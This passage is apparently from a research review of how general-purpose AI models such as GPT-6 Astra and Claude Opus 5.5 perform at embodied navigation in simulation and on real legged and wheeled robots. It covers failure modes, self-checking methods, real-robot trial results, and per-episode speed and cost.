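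The most common underlying problem, in 11 of the 18 episodes, was that the model matched the instruction to something it saw early on and did not revise that match. One instruction mentioned glass information panes. The model mistook the first glass display case it saw for them, walked past it to a doorway where the red carpet continued, then turned back and stopped at the case, 9.5 m from the goal with 444 moves left. In another episode, it followed a red carpet through six rooms, wrote that it might have gone too far, carried on, and stopped beside the wrong fire extinguisher, 34 m from the goal.

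The model ended 15 of the 18 episodes with a message that it couldn't confirm its arrival, and it claimed success in only one. The right alternative had been in view in 14 episodes. More knowledge of homes would not obviously help with these failures. The model needed to respond to its uncertainty by going back to check the other doorway.

In ten of the episodes, the robot failed to move forward, but the tool reported the moves as completed. Once, the model spent more than 100 moves facing the same doorway. A collision signal would have shown that the robot was stuck.

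Like trained policies, general-purpose models follow a wrong turn too far and get stuck on obstacles. But the strongest general-purpose models are much better than trained policies at stopping once they have found the goal. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 3 m of the goal at some point in 84.7% of episodes and succeeded in 82.3%, a difference of 2.4 points. In Li and colleagues' tests on the same episodes, the difference was 5 points for LightNav-0, 11 for StreamVLN and NaVILA, and 16 for AwareVLN. When the strongest models fail, it is therefore mostly because their route never reaches the goal.

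General-purpose models can recover from problems while navigating, but not reliably. In 300 runs with GPT-6 Astra at its higher effort setting, Dai and colleagues found 44 in which the model detected a problem and changed its route or movements. It reached the goal in 23 of those 44. Across both effort settings, the model succeeded in all six runs on 62 of the 100 tasks, failed in all six on eight, and had mixed results on the other 30.

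Shi and colleagues tried to make checking routine. Their system sets one short-term goal at a time, such as getting through a particular doorway, and asks the model whether the new view shows that it has succeeded. This raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 74.0% to 79.0% on R2R-CE and from 76.3% to 82.5% on RxR-CE. Two weaker models gained 4 to 6 points. The gains are modest for samples of this size, but success rose in every comparison. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of checking and setting short-term goals.

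Another weakness is route efficiency in object search. In the Galbot Team's test, GPT-6 Astra found far more objects than LightNav-0, but its successful routes were no more direct. Average path efficiency was 0.53 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.57 for LightNav-0 on HM3D, and 0.40 and 0.42 on Matterport3D. GPT-6 Astra probably succeeded in some harder searches, which would lower its average. Even so, a model that had a good sense of where objects belong and could use it might be expected to take shorter routes.

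Longer tasks remain difficult. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra after letting it study demonstrations from the training buildings and write itself notes, and allowed it up to ten times the usual number of moves. Its success rate reached about 90% on R2R-CE and RxR-CE. On LHPR-VLN, where tasks have several stages, its success rate was the lowest of the twelve settings tested, and the extra moves helped only a little. The model sometimes lost track of its plan on the way to an intermediate destination and wandered.

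### Real robots, time and cost

Zhou and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, which was weaker than their best model, control a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot in 31 trials at two indoor sites. It succeeded in 21. They designed the tasks by hand to probe particular abilities, so the success rate isn't an estimate of how often the robot would succeed in general.

The model completed all four tasks with a condition, including one in which the robot had to go to different objects depending on whether 1 + 1 is 3. It failed both counting tasks. In one, the robot turned after the third pillar instead of the second. Doorways caused trouble because the camera is at the front of the robot. In one trial, the model turned the robot as soon as the camera was through the opening, and the robot's rear caught on the wall. In another, the model requested a turn of about 90 degrees and the robot turned only about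 11, but the tool reported the requested turn, and the model continued as though the robot were facing the right way.

Shi and colleagues ran a Go2 robot with GPT-6 Astra and their checking system on eight routes of 15 to 20 m, three times each. The robot succeeded in 20 of 24 trials (83%). Of the trained policies they list, JanusVLN succeeded 50% of the time, StreamVLN 25%, and NaVILA and AwareVLN 21% each. AwareVLN scores 65.4% in simulation, far above its result on the robot. The paper takes the trained policies' scores from existing records and doesn't describe how those trials were run, so the comparison may not be fair.

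Other real-robot results are less impressive. *AgenticNav*, using GPT-5.5 and four cameras, succeeded in 19 of 35 trials in a laboratory, an office and an outdoor plaza. It succeeded in 13 with one camera, and SmartWay succeeded in 8. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, GPT-6 Astra had no demonstrations to study and completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on a wheeled robot.

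Speed and cost vary widely between models. The table gives Zhou and colleagues' averages per simulated R2R-CE episode, where the shortest route is about 9 m long.

| Model | Success rate (%) | Seconds per episode | Cost per episode (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.3 | 379 | 3.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7 | 193 | 0.90 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.0 | 141 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3 | 108 | 0.21 |
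| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 202 | 0.68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 takes about a second per move, similar to some of the small trained models, because it usually orders about three moves at a time. But the simulator carries out each move almost instantly, while a real robot takes time to move and also has to wait for a remote model to answer while people and doors may be moving around it. Time and money are no longer much of an obstacle to benchmark tests. At these rates, running Opus 5.5 on all 1,839 episodes of the unseen split would cost about $390 and take 55 hours, and would remove most of the uncertainty from testing only 100.
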